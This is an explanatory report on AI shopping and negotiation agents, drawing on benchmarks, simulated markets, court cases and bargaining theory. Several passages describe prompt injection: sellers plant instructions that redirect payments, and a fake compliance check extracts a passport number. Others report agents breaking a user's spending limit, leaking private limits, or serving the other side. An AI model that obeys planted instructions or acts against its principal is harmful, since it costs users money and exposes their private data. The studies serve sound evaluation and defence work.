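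Visa has a stake in the results. It sells services for agent purchases, and in December 2025 it predicted that 2025 would be the last year consumers shopped and checked out alone. A high failure rate does not support that forecast, though it may help sell products that promise trust. The exact figures are also slightly uncertain, since 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成* gives a pass rate of 56.6%. The test stops before checkout and payment, so it does not capture errors at those stages.

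### A shop with shuffled shelves

Visa's tasks have right and wrong answers, but sensible shoppers can choose different products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what sways an agent's choice rather than whether the choice was correct. They built a mock online shop and had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy everyday goods from it. Each page showed eight products. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random. The labels were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick", which is the platform's endorsement, and a low-stock warning. Better products were no more likely to carry these labels, so any difference in sales came from the labels.

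Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. The researchers fitted these with a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices among several options. In the logit model, each product has a score, which is the sum of the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks a product is e raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of e raised to the score of each product on the page.

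For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick label adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the label, its odds are 2.9 to 9, a 24% chance. The table shows how other changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The first three rows are the researchers' figures, and the last two are calculated from their coefficients.

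| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All the models are more likely to choose products that are cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as a careful shopper would be. The trade-offs they make between price and other features are odder. With Claude Sonnet 4, a $20 mouse pad that gains the Overall Pick label sells as well at $38 as it did at $20 without the label. With GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star offsets a 67% price increase, and few people would knowingly pay that much for it. The study has no human baseline, so it can't establish that agents choose worse than people do. Its estimates of price sensitivity are close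 to earlier estimates for human shoppers, who also respond to badges and rankings.

A preference for certain positions is harder to justify, because a product's position tells the buyer nothing about it when the shop arranges products at random. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. All three models favoured the top row, but according to researchers at Columbia Business School, GPT-4.1 leaned towards the left, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right. The bias persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, the form in which a shop might give its catalogue to agents. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

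Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick label, but some position bias remained. Software might reduce that bias more effectively than instructions by shuffling the list, asking the model several times and keeping the product it chooses most often.

More reasoning may also reduce the effect of list position. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did and were less put off by a low rank, though they tended to skip the middle of the list. Position affected their final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort. The bias therefore depends partly on settings that the agent's supplier usually controls. Extra reasoning costs the supplier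 money, so a free agent may well run on the settings that produce the most bias.

### New model, new favourite

Agents often concentrate their choices on one or two products and ignore the rest, and their favourites can change when the model is updated. Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing site's account of the research by Allouah and colleagues, gives an example from iPhone cases. GPT-4.1 picked one brand 63% of the time. Given the same cases, its successor picked that brand only 5% of the time and a different one 95% of the time. Moving from a preview of a Gemini model to its final release also changed how sales were split among products and reversed the model's position bias.

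A buyer may hardly notice such a switch, since most phone cases are similar. It matters more for purchases where she has spent time correcting her agent, because corrections that suited the old model may not suit the new one. The seller could lose most of its sales through that agent after the same update, even if its product and price stay the same.

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether sellers can win such customers back by rewriting their descriptions. They recorded an agent's choices over 200 trials, then asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. Over another 200 trials, the product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect,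 but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points with Gemini. Nobody knows how much of the gain would remain if every seller rewrote their descriptions this way.

These models are now old. In a poster covering Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports that models still penalise products with the Sponsored label, reward those the platform endorses and differ in the positions they favour. But newer agents make fewer mistakes on simple tasks where one product is clearly best.

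### When the seller has an agent too

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market in which both buyers and sellers have agents, whereas the mock shop only displayed products on a page. In one example, a customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent has this request but no list of which restaurants qualify, while each restaurant's agent has its menu, prices and amenities but not her request or budget. Her agent searches, sends questions, receives order proposals and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran the experiments with building contractors as well as restaurants.

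A purchase counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer asked for. Her gain is then the value of the meal, set at twice its average price, minus what she pays. If the flautas cost $11 on average, she values the right meal at $22 and gains $12 by paying $10. If she also asked for live music and her agent pays $9 at a restaurant without it, she loses the full $9. This scoring often overstates the cost of errors, since most people would still eat the flautas.

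With ordinary keyword search, agents running on the leading commercial models did better than picking either a random restaurant or the cheapest one from those that served the right dishes. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so most of their shortfall with keyword search came from finding candidates.

When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses wasn't associated with better outcomes. The researchers suspect that a long list leads agents to contact poor matches, whose proposals then arrive first.

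Agents chose the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, but the model still picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

Taking the first offer that meets every requirement can be reasonable when delay would do harm, but it loses much of the benefit of having an agent, which could ask forty plumbers for quotes and compare them. Plumbers who learned that agents choose this way would also gain more by replying faster than by charging less. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by holding all proposals until a deadline and releasing them together.

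The order of search results mattered much less here than in the mock shop. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, though both had shown strong position biases in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues. A model's bias in one shop therefore does not reliably predict its bias in another. The bias may have been weaker here because the list was shorter or because the agents could question the businesses before choosing.

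Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, some spread scare stories about rivals, and some planted text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the strongest injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used prompt injection, and invented credentials also worked on the small models.

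More recent models may be harder to fool. But real fraudsters would keep changing their methods, which the simulated businesses did not do when they failed. How well a shopper's agent resists manipulation may depend on which model its supplier can afford to run.

### Bringing an agent or borrowing one

The agents in that simulation were told to serve their customers, so every loss came from a mistake. A commercial agent also has a supplier, whose interests may differ from the shopper's. Shoppers bring a user-controlled agent, such as Meta's Muse, to a marketplace from outside, while the marketplace provides a platform agent, such as Alexa for Shopping on Amazon. Economists call the first kind "bring-your-own" agents and the second kind "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes a bowling alley lends for use on its own lanes.

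| | User-controlled agent | Platform agent |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | Can compare many shops, if they let it in | Works mainly where its owner sells |
| Data | Can use the shopper's emails and purchases elsewhere, but sees only what the shop shows customers | Knows her past orders there and can use the shop's own stock and sales records |
| Steering | Its supplier may favour advertisers or partners | The marketplace may favour its own goods or sellers who pay |
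| Lock-in | Her preferences stay with the agent's supplier | Her preferences and order history stay with the marketplace |

A platform agent may be the better choice for reordering printer ink, since it already has the printer's details and can easily read the shop's pages. It is less useful for finding out whether another shop sells the ink for less, and the agent's owner has little reason to provide that information.

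Users choose a "user-controlled" agent, but someone else may pay for it. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it has a motive to steer shoppers who use Muse in a marketplace. A subscription would weaken that motive, although a supplier can always collect money from both shoppers and sellers.

Lock-in affects both kinds of agent. Jake Nesler taught a trading agent how much risk he likes to take, and if he couldn't transfer those preferences to a new supplier's agent, he would have to teach them again. A supplier that knows this can give him slightly worse service and still expect to keep him. Keeping the preferences in a document that any agent can read would reduce the problem, though the document wouldn't capture what an agent has learned from years of orders.

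Independence doesn't seem to make shoppers trust an agent more. In a Visa survey reported by Chain Store Age, 36% trusted AI systems backed by a bank and 28% trusted independent agents. Respondents may have been thinking about who would protect their money rather than who would choose products for them. Visa works with banks, so it has an interest in this result.

### How commissions could bias a free agent

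Running an agent costs money, and if the shopper doesn't pay, sellers might. Suppose television A would leave her $60 better off after paying for it, and its maker pays no commission. Television B would leave her $50 better off, and its maker pays the agent's supplier a $15 commission per sale. An agent that considers only her interests picks A. An agent that gives the commission the same weight as her benefit scores A at 60 and B at 65, so it picks B. She ends up $10 worse off than she would have been with A, and the supplier gains $15. She will probably still be pleased with B, because it is a decent television.

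If B left her only $40 better off, its score would be 55 and the agent would pick A. Commissions therefore change the agent's choice when the options are close, which is when a shopper finds the choice hardest to check. A spending cap does not protect her, because B may be the cheaper set.

The form of the commission also affects what the agent buys. If both makers paid $15, the agent would again choose A, but it would have a reason to buy something even when buying nothing was the right choice. A commission set as a percentage of the price would push it towards expensive sets. Advertising can influence the choice before the agent compares any products. If sellers pay for places among the twenty products it examines, the agent can compare those twenty impartially and still miss the best one.

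There is good evidence that someone could steer shoppers this way. The data analysts in Anthropic's experiment usually chose whichever method their agent argued for. Marketplaces also have a record of favouring themselves. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own price-comparison service better placement than rival services, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

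The mock-shop experiment points to another way to steer agents, one that needs no cooperation from the agent's supplier. The models were less likely to choose products labelled Sponsored, but more likely to choose those with the platform's own Overall Pick label. A marketplace could put that label on whichever product earned it the most and raise the product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, even when shoppers used agents from outside the platform.

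Evidence that commercial shopping agents already steer people is much weaker. In the Visa survey, nearly half of the Gen Z and millennial users of AI shopping assistants said that AI recommendations had led them to buy things they wouldn't otherwise have considered, but good recommendations do that too. None of these findings shows an agent favouring a seller because the seller paid.

An audit could test whether commissions steer an agent's choices by offering it the same products with the commissions switched between them. Outsiders can shuffle products and prices in a mock shop, but they would need the agent supplier's records to know who pays the supplier and how much. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or evaluators publish a profile of how sensitive each agent is to price, position and labels, so that shoppers can compare agents. Each model update would require a new profile.

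### Amazon against Perplexity

An agent can only compare shops that give it access. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Amazon, as reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agent shopping, but Perplexity later resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In November 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop.

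Amazon sued Perplexity the same month, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, though Engadget dates the suit to March 2026. Amazon accused the company of secretly entering private customer accounts and creating security risks. In March, a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and barred its agent from Amazon while the case went on.

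On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. To win under the act, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The court thought Amazon would probably fail on the first point because Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

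The ruling against Amazon's bid to block Perplexity was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms for their users. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit itself is undecided, and Amazon can still argue its case in the San Francisco court where it began.

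In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judges gave a preliminary view on the federal act and a similar Californian law, and they did not order Amazon to admit anyone. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agents.

Retailers can still use technical barriers against agents, and several do. Amazon has blocked Muse and has stopped Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, from completing orders, Realtid reports, citing CNBC. eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's also restrict or block agents. Amazon has its own tool, "Buy For Me", that shops at other retailers.

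### Should a shop have to let agents in?

The platforms' security argument has some merit. An outside agent may hold a customer's password and payment details, and the Microsoft experiment showed that planted text could redirect payments made by weaker models. The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* cites a survey by the fraud-prevention firm SEON in which half of US adults were uncomfortable with agents using their card details. But the risk varies greatly between models, which is a better argument for a minimum standard than for a ban on all agents.

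Shops also have to handle the complaint and the return when an outside agent buys the wrong television. In Visa's test, up to about a quarter of runs ended in a purchase that failed the test's criteria, so these errors could become expensive. But platforms' own agents also run on language models, and nothing in the test suggests that they choose better.

Shopping agents may threaten Amazon's advertising less than Perplexity suggests. Perplexity says it is fighting for people's right to choose their own AI, and that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". Amazon does have a lot of advertising to protect. But while the mock-shop agents were less likely to choose products labelled Sponsored, they were more likely to choose those in the top row, so a seller that pays for a place there might still benefit overall.

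Blocking outside agents could weaken competition whatever Amazon's motives are. If a large marketplace admits only its own agent, shoppers cannot replace that agent with a better one, and comparing prices with other shops becomes hard again. An agent that cannot enter the cheapest shop will recommend the second-cheapest, and the user won't know unless the agent also lists the shops that blocked it. A marketplace that blocks agents loses some sales, but very few while agents make so few purchases. It would lose more if more people shopped through agents.

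Disclosure is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Amazon's request that agents identify themselves seems reasonable, since a shop needs to know what is using its customers' accounts to spot fraud. But once an agent identifies itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. That gives agents a reason to hide what they are, which makes shops more suspicious of them. A rule that required agents to identify themselves, and shops to admit those that met a security standard, would address both complaints. It would also have to prevent shops from writing a standard that only their own agents could meet.

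## How agents negotiate

Most shops show an agent a fixed price, but some sellers will negotiate. A company can offer a discount to a customer who is about to cancel, a landlord can waive a month's rent, and someone selling a used bicycle expects offers. To bargain with them, an agent needs to know its principal's reservation price, the worst price she would accept.

That price depends on what she would do otherwise. Suppose a student wants to buy a neighbour's bicycle. A shop sells a similar one for $260 with a guarantee that she values at $20, so she should pay the neighbour no more than $240. A dealer has offered the neighbour $160, so he should accept no less. Any price between $160 and $240 leaves both of them better off, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. If the dealer had offered $250, there would be no such zone, and the student's agent should buy the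 shop's bicycle.

An agent can improve its principal's position before it starts haggling. If it finds another shop that sells the same bicycle and guarantee for $230, the student's reservation price falls to $210, and she can turn down offers she would have had to accept before.

An agent can ignore its user's spending limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but committed the buyer to paying $900, which was worse for the buyer than no deal.

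### Dividing a gain and enlarging it

Selling the bicycle creates a gain of $80, the difference between the two reservation prices, and the sale price only determines how the neighbour and the student split it. At $220, the neighbour gets $60 and the student gets $20. If either one's agent negotiates a better price, the other person's share shrinks by the same amount.

When there is more than one term to settle, the two sides can also increase their combined gain. Suppose a tenant and a landlord have agreed on a rent for one year. A second year would save the landlord $1,200 in lost rent and advertising costs. The tenant expects to stay anyway, so she values the flexibility she would give up at only about $300. If she signs for two years and he takes $700 off the total rent, she gains about $400 and he gains $500. Negotiation researchers call it log-rolling when each side gives way on the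 term it cares about less.

To find such a trade, at least one side has to reveal some information. The landlord won't think to offer a discount for a second year unless the tenant's agent says she might stay. But if the agent adds that the commitment costs her only $300, he can offer $310 and keep nearly all of the $900. Much of an agent's skill in negotiation is in telling the other side what its client wants without revealing how little the client would accept.

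### Shopping for headphones, turn by turn

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had one AI agent buy wireless headphones from another. In one conversation, they told the buyer's agent that it was shopping for a graduate student on a very tight budget. They didn't give it a dollar figure, but they had set her limit at $50 for scoring. The seller's agent had five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99, instructions to answer honestly, and permission to take up to 10% off if the buyer asked.

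The buyer's agent opens by presenting itself as a graduate student who needs headphones that "won't drain my wallet" for the library and public transit. It reveals that money is short before hearing a price. The seller's agent recommends the $49.99 pair and mentions another at $89.99 with longer battery life and better noise cancelling.

The buyer's agent then asks whether the better noise cancelling is noticeable, and whether paying $90 instead of $50 makes sense for someone who can charge her headphones between study days. The seller's agent replies that the cheaper pair is enough.

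At this point the buyer's agent says the cheaper pair meets all its needs, but instead of buying them, it asks whether they are comfortable for hours at a time. The seller's agent admits that the padding is fairly basic and points to the $89.99 pair and another at $149.99. In its last message, the buyer's agent says that its study sessions may last six to eight hours, and that spending $40 more would make sense if comfort affected its concentration. The transcript ends without a purchase.

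The agent asked sensible questions but never bargained. Asking for a discount could have saved the student about $5 on the cheaper pair. The agent also told the seller it might pay $90, well above the limit the researchers had in mind. The seller's honesty partly protected the student, since a seller on commission might not have told her that the cheapest pair was good enough.

### What better bargaining cannot remove

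A more capable agent would probably have asked for the discount. But some deals fail even when both sides bargain as well as possible, because each gains by hiding its reservation price.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson showed this in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In their game, a buyer and a seller each write down a price in secret. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade. The buyer's value, *v*, and the seller's cost, *c*, are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side knows its own number but only the probability distribution of the other's.

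If both wrote down their true numbers, they would trade whenever a deal was worthwhile. But a buyer who lowers her offer by a dollar pays 50 cents less whenever the deal still goes through, so she offers less than the bicycle is worth to her. The seller asks for more than his cost for the same reason. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on while the other sticks to its own:

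- The buyer offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12.
- The seller asks (2/3)*c* + 1/4.

Let 1 stand for $400. The student, who values the bicycle at $240, offers $193. The neighbour, who would take $160, asks for $207. They don't trade, so they lose the $80 gain.

She would gain nothing by offering more or less than $193. The seller's possible asking prices run evenly from $100 to $367, so 35% of them are below $193. Offering a dollar less would save her 50 cents in those cases, or 17.5 cents on average. It would also lose her the deal if his asking price fell within that last dollar, a chance of about 1 in 267. Such a deal is worth about $47 to her, so the expected loss is also 17.5 cents.

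A deal goes through only if the offer reaches the asking price, which requires (2/3)*v* + 1/12 ≥ (2/3)*c* + 1/4. This simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. For the bicycle, the two sides trade only when the buyer values it at least $100 more than the seller does.

To find the total loss, let *d* be the difference *v* − *c*. Positive differences occur with density 1 − *d*, so small differences are more common than large ones. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The average gain in equilibrium is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or 84% of what is possible. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% of all pairs trade, so about 44% of worthwhile deals fail. The loss in value is only 16% because the failed deals are the ones with the least to gain.

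A cleverer procedure cannot close this gap. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no bargaining procedure makes every worthwhile deal happen without outside money or compulsion. They also showed that no procedure can achieve more than 84% in this example. This limit applies however many messages the two sides exchange, so faster or more patient agents cannot exceed it.

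The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each valuation is private and independent of the other.
- The possible valuations cover continuous ranges that overlap. If every buyer valued the bicycle above $200 and every seller below it, a fixed price of $200 would always work.
- Both sides know the odds, care only about their average gain in money, and will mislead each other if it pays.
- Either side can walk away, and nobody subsidises the deal.

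Suppose an outsider subsidises the deal so that the student pays whatever cost the neighbour states and the neighbour receives whatever value the student states. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But the student pays $160 and the neighbour receives $240, so the outsider has to put in $80, which is the entire gain from the deal.

AI agents might weaken the first assumption by proving some facts about their principals. A seller whose dealer had offered him $230 would want his agent to show the written offer, and buyers might then suspect that a seller who shows nothing has a much lower offer. Instructing agents to be honest is less promising. Two honest agents would close every worthwhile deal, but each principal would do better if his own agent lied and the other's stayed honest.

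### Warmth and dominance in a competition

The theory assumes that both sides calculate perfectly and does not cover manners. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI agents, to see which styles of negotiation work for them. In the first version of the study, all the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts, not the strength of the model.

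The 253 entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. They then submitted prompts for a scenario they had not seen in advance, the sale of a used table, and revised them before the final. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, the agents had several terms to settle and could increase their joint gain by conceding on terms that mattered less to them in return for terms that mattered more (log-rolling). Any agent could walk away. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The later version, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

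Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on winning). The table gives the results from the first version. The results for value created come from the rental and job scenarios.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Higher | No significant difference |
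| Value created for both sides | Higher overall, but no significant difference when there was a deal | Lower when there was a deal |
| Value claimed for oneself | Higher overall in the rental and job scenarios, but lower when there was a deal | Higher when there was a deal |

Warm agents therefore did well because they reached more deals, despite getting slightly less from each. For example, a warm agent that earns 50 points per deal and reaches a deal 80% of the time would average 40 points, while a cold one that earns 60 points but reaches a deal only 60% of the time would average 36. A principal with an excellent alternative might still prefer the cold agent, since she would lose little if the negotiation failed. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

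Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse, but the first version found no significant effect of dominance on the agreement rate. The larger set of negotiations may have revealed an effect, or "aggressive" may cover agents that were cold as well as dominant. In Project Swap, ruthless agents did very slightly better than cooperative ones, so the advantage of warmth may not hold in every kind of trade.

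Because entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, it is unclear whether warmth caused the extra deals. People who asked for empathy may have written better instructions in other ways. The best all-round entrant told their agent to work out its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than about 93% of the other agents. Some entrants used tactics that would make little sense against a person, such as planting commands to make the other agent disclose its position.

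All the results in the table come from simulated deals between AI agents. The researchers also had 259 people bargain with the agents in 1,550 negotiations. People's ratings of how the negotiation felt correlated moderately (0.54) with those given by AI agents. This suggests that warmth makes a similar impression on people and agents, but it doesn't show that warmth wins as many deals from people as from agents.

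### Adviser, coach or delegate

Someone with a good negotiating agent still has to decide how much of the negotiation to hand over. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements with 243 people, who played in groups of three for a small cash bonus.

The players traded coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody could see the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software chose one of them at random. After nine turns, the players kept whatever value they had added to their original chips.

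Each group played three games, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate moved on behalf of the player, who could read its reasons but not stop the move. Players could also act without help on any turn, and the other players couldn't tell whether they had used help.

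Because the researchers set the chips' values, they could calculate the largest total gain possible for each group. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of that maximum. The table shows how far groups in each kind of game exceeded that figure, and which kind of help players said they would choose if they played again.

| Help available | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | Players who would choose it |
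|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 percentage points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 percentage points | 19% |
| None | Baseline | 21% |

The mode people liked best earned them almost nothing, while the delegate earned them the most. The delegate's lead is uncertain, though. Its p-value is 0.033 on its own, which would normally count as statistically significant, but 0.10 after correcting for the three modes tested. The comparison group also came from an earlier experiment, so something other than the AI may have changed in between.

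Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they altered it 29% of the time, and about half of those alterations made the trade smaller. The coach had even less influence, as only 30.5% of its users changed their offer after hearing its comments.

The trades only partly fit this explanation. Accepted offers that players made with AI help were worth 3.20 on the game's scale in adviser games and 3.29 in delegate games. The gap was larger for offers that players made by themselves, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The delegates may have improved everyone's trading by exposing players to better offers. Or skilled players may have been more willing to act for themselves when the only help available meant giving up control, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

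The design also put the adviser at a disadvantage. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond, which left players little time to read its advice.

The players' preference for the adviser was understandable. Nobody had told them that the AI could outperform people at this game, and one player who chose the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." In a negotiation over a salary or a divorce, a person might reasonably give up some money to keep that control. The experiment involved real people and real bonuses, but the game was artificial, and the players were strangers who didn't have to work or live with each other afterwards.

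### How an agent gives its principal away

People who delegate a negotiation to an agent usually have to give it private information. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests whether agents keep that information private and stay within their authority. Its 1,764 scenarios include negotiations over refunds, medical bills, rental deposits and second-hand sales. Each scenario gives the agent its principal's limit, some private facts about her, and the steps that need her approval. The other side follows a script. If the agent reveals the limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and doesn't change its offer.

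In one scenario, a broadband company offers a customer $140 in credit. Her agent asks for $165, then adds that she will file a formal complaint if they cannot agree "at or above $145". The company settles at $145. The agent stayed within its mandate and improved on the first offer, but by revealing that $145 was acceptable, it gave up any chance of getting more. The agent ran on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had the best overall score of the 17 models tested.

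Agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. They accepted a deal worse than the limit much less often, in 1% to 26% of negotiations. The limit is therefore fairly good at stopping bad deals, but many agents don't keep it secret.

Liu measured the loss from this by running the same negotiations with and without one sentence that stated the limit. A simple rule-following program got 70% of the available gain without the sentence and nothing with it. Two language models lost about 30% of the available gain, counting only the negotiations where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence.

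These costs are close to a worst case because the script exploits every disclosure, whereas current AI negotiators often fail to use a limit they have learned. But the test doesn't count subtler leaks, such as concessions that slow as they near the limit. The whole test is simulated, including the principal. It uses only models that anyone can download and run, and their reasoning is switched off or set low, so leading commercial agents may behave quite differently.

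An agent can also start serving the other side. In another scenario, the company's message contained a fake compliance check that required customers' agents to confirm a passport number and home address, and the agent, running on Gemma-4-12B, supplied both. Across the 17 models, agents obeyed planted instructions like this in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. In their headphone experiment, Alavi and Nozari explicitly told the buyer's agent that it was the customer, to guard against a milder version of the problem in which it began to act like a shop assistant.

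A completed deal is therefore weak evidence that an agent has done its job. In Liu's test, 48% of agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu tried remedies on only one model, and neither a checklist of duties nor software that blocked unauthorised steps significantly raised the rate of fully faithful results. The software stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't check the agent's messages, so the agent could still reveal the limit.

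A different design would keep the limit from the agent. Separate software could hold the number and report to the agent only whether a given offer was acceptable. The agent couldn't reveal a figure it had never seen, although the other side could still learn something from the offers the agent refused.

### Giving away the limit while staying in role

An agent can reveal roughly what its principal would pay even if it never states a limit or leaves its role. To measure this, Alavi and Nozari ran 720 conversations about buying headphones. In half of them, the buyer's agent had a description of its principal, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, but no budget. In the other half, it had a dollar budget and strict orders to keep it secret, but no description. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

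| Limit set by the researchers | Average estimate, agent with a description | Average estimate, agent with a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Each extra $100 in the limit raised the estimate by about $100 when the agents had descriptions, but by only $21 when they had secret budgets. An agent that represents a poor student well shops like one, and the seller can detect this. The student's agent considered whether an extra $40 was justified, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and did not object to a $399.99 pair.

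Removing the buyer's job, hobbies, possessions and finances from the conversations made little difference, as each extra $100 still raised the estimate by $93. Removing all financial language from the original descriptions reduced that increase to $85. Telling the agent not to mention money is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiment was also a pure simulation, and the leak may be smaller outside it. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader. It could recognise types of shopper that it had itself acted out, which another model might find harder. The researchers also decided what each type of shopper would pay, whereas some real graduate students spend $400 on headphones. Even with the descriptions, individual estimates were off by $48 on average. The seller couldn't raise its prices, so the experiment didn't measure how much a buyer would lose.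 A real seller might withhold a discount or recommend a more expensive pair.

A secret budget leaked much less than a description, but it gave the agent no information about what to buy. Alavi and Nozari suggest a compromise, an intermediary that turns the description into a generic request before the seller's agent sees anything. For headphones, "comfortable for eight hours, with a 30-hour battery" may be all the seller needs to know. But a tenant could lose money this way, because an agent that hides her plan to stay for two years also gives up the trade that would have lowered her rent.

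## Bargaining when one side has the stronger agent

A leaked limit or a forgotten discount costs a principal most when the other side's agent is good enough to exploit it. To find out how much a difference in skill is worth, Anthropic ran a market in December 2025 in which agents traded real belongings, and published the results in April 2026 as *Project Deal*. The week-long market worked like classified ads and involved 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office.

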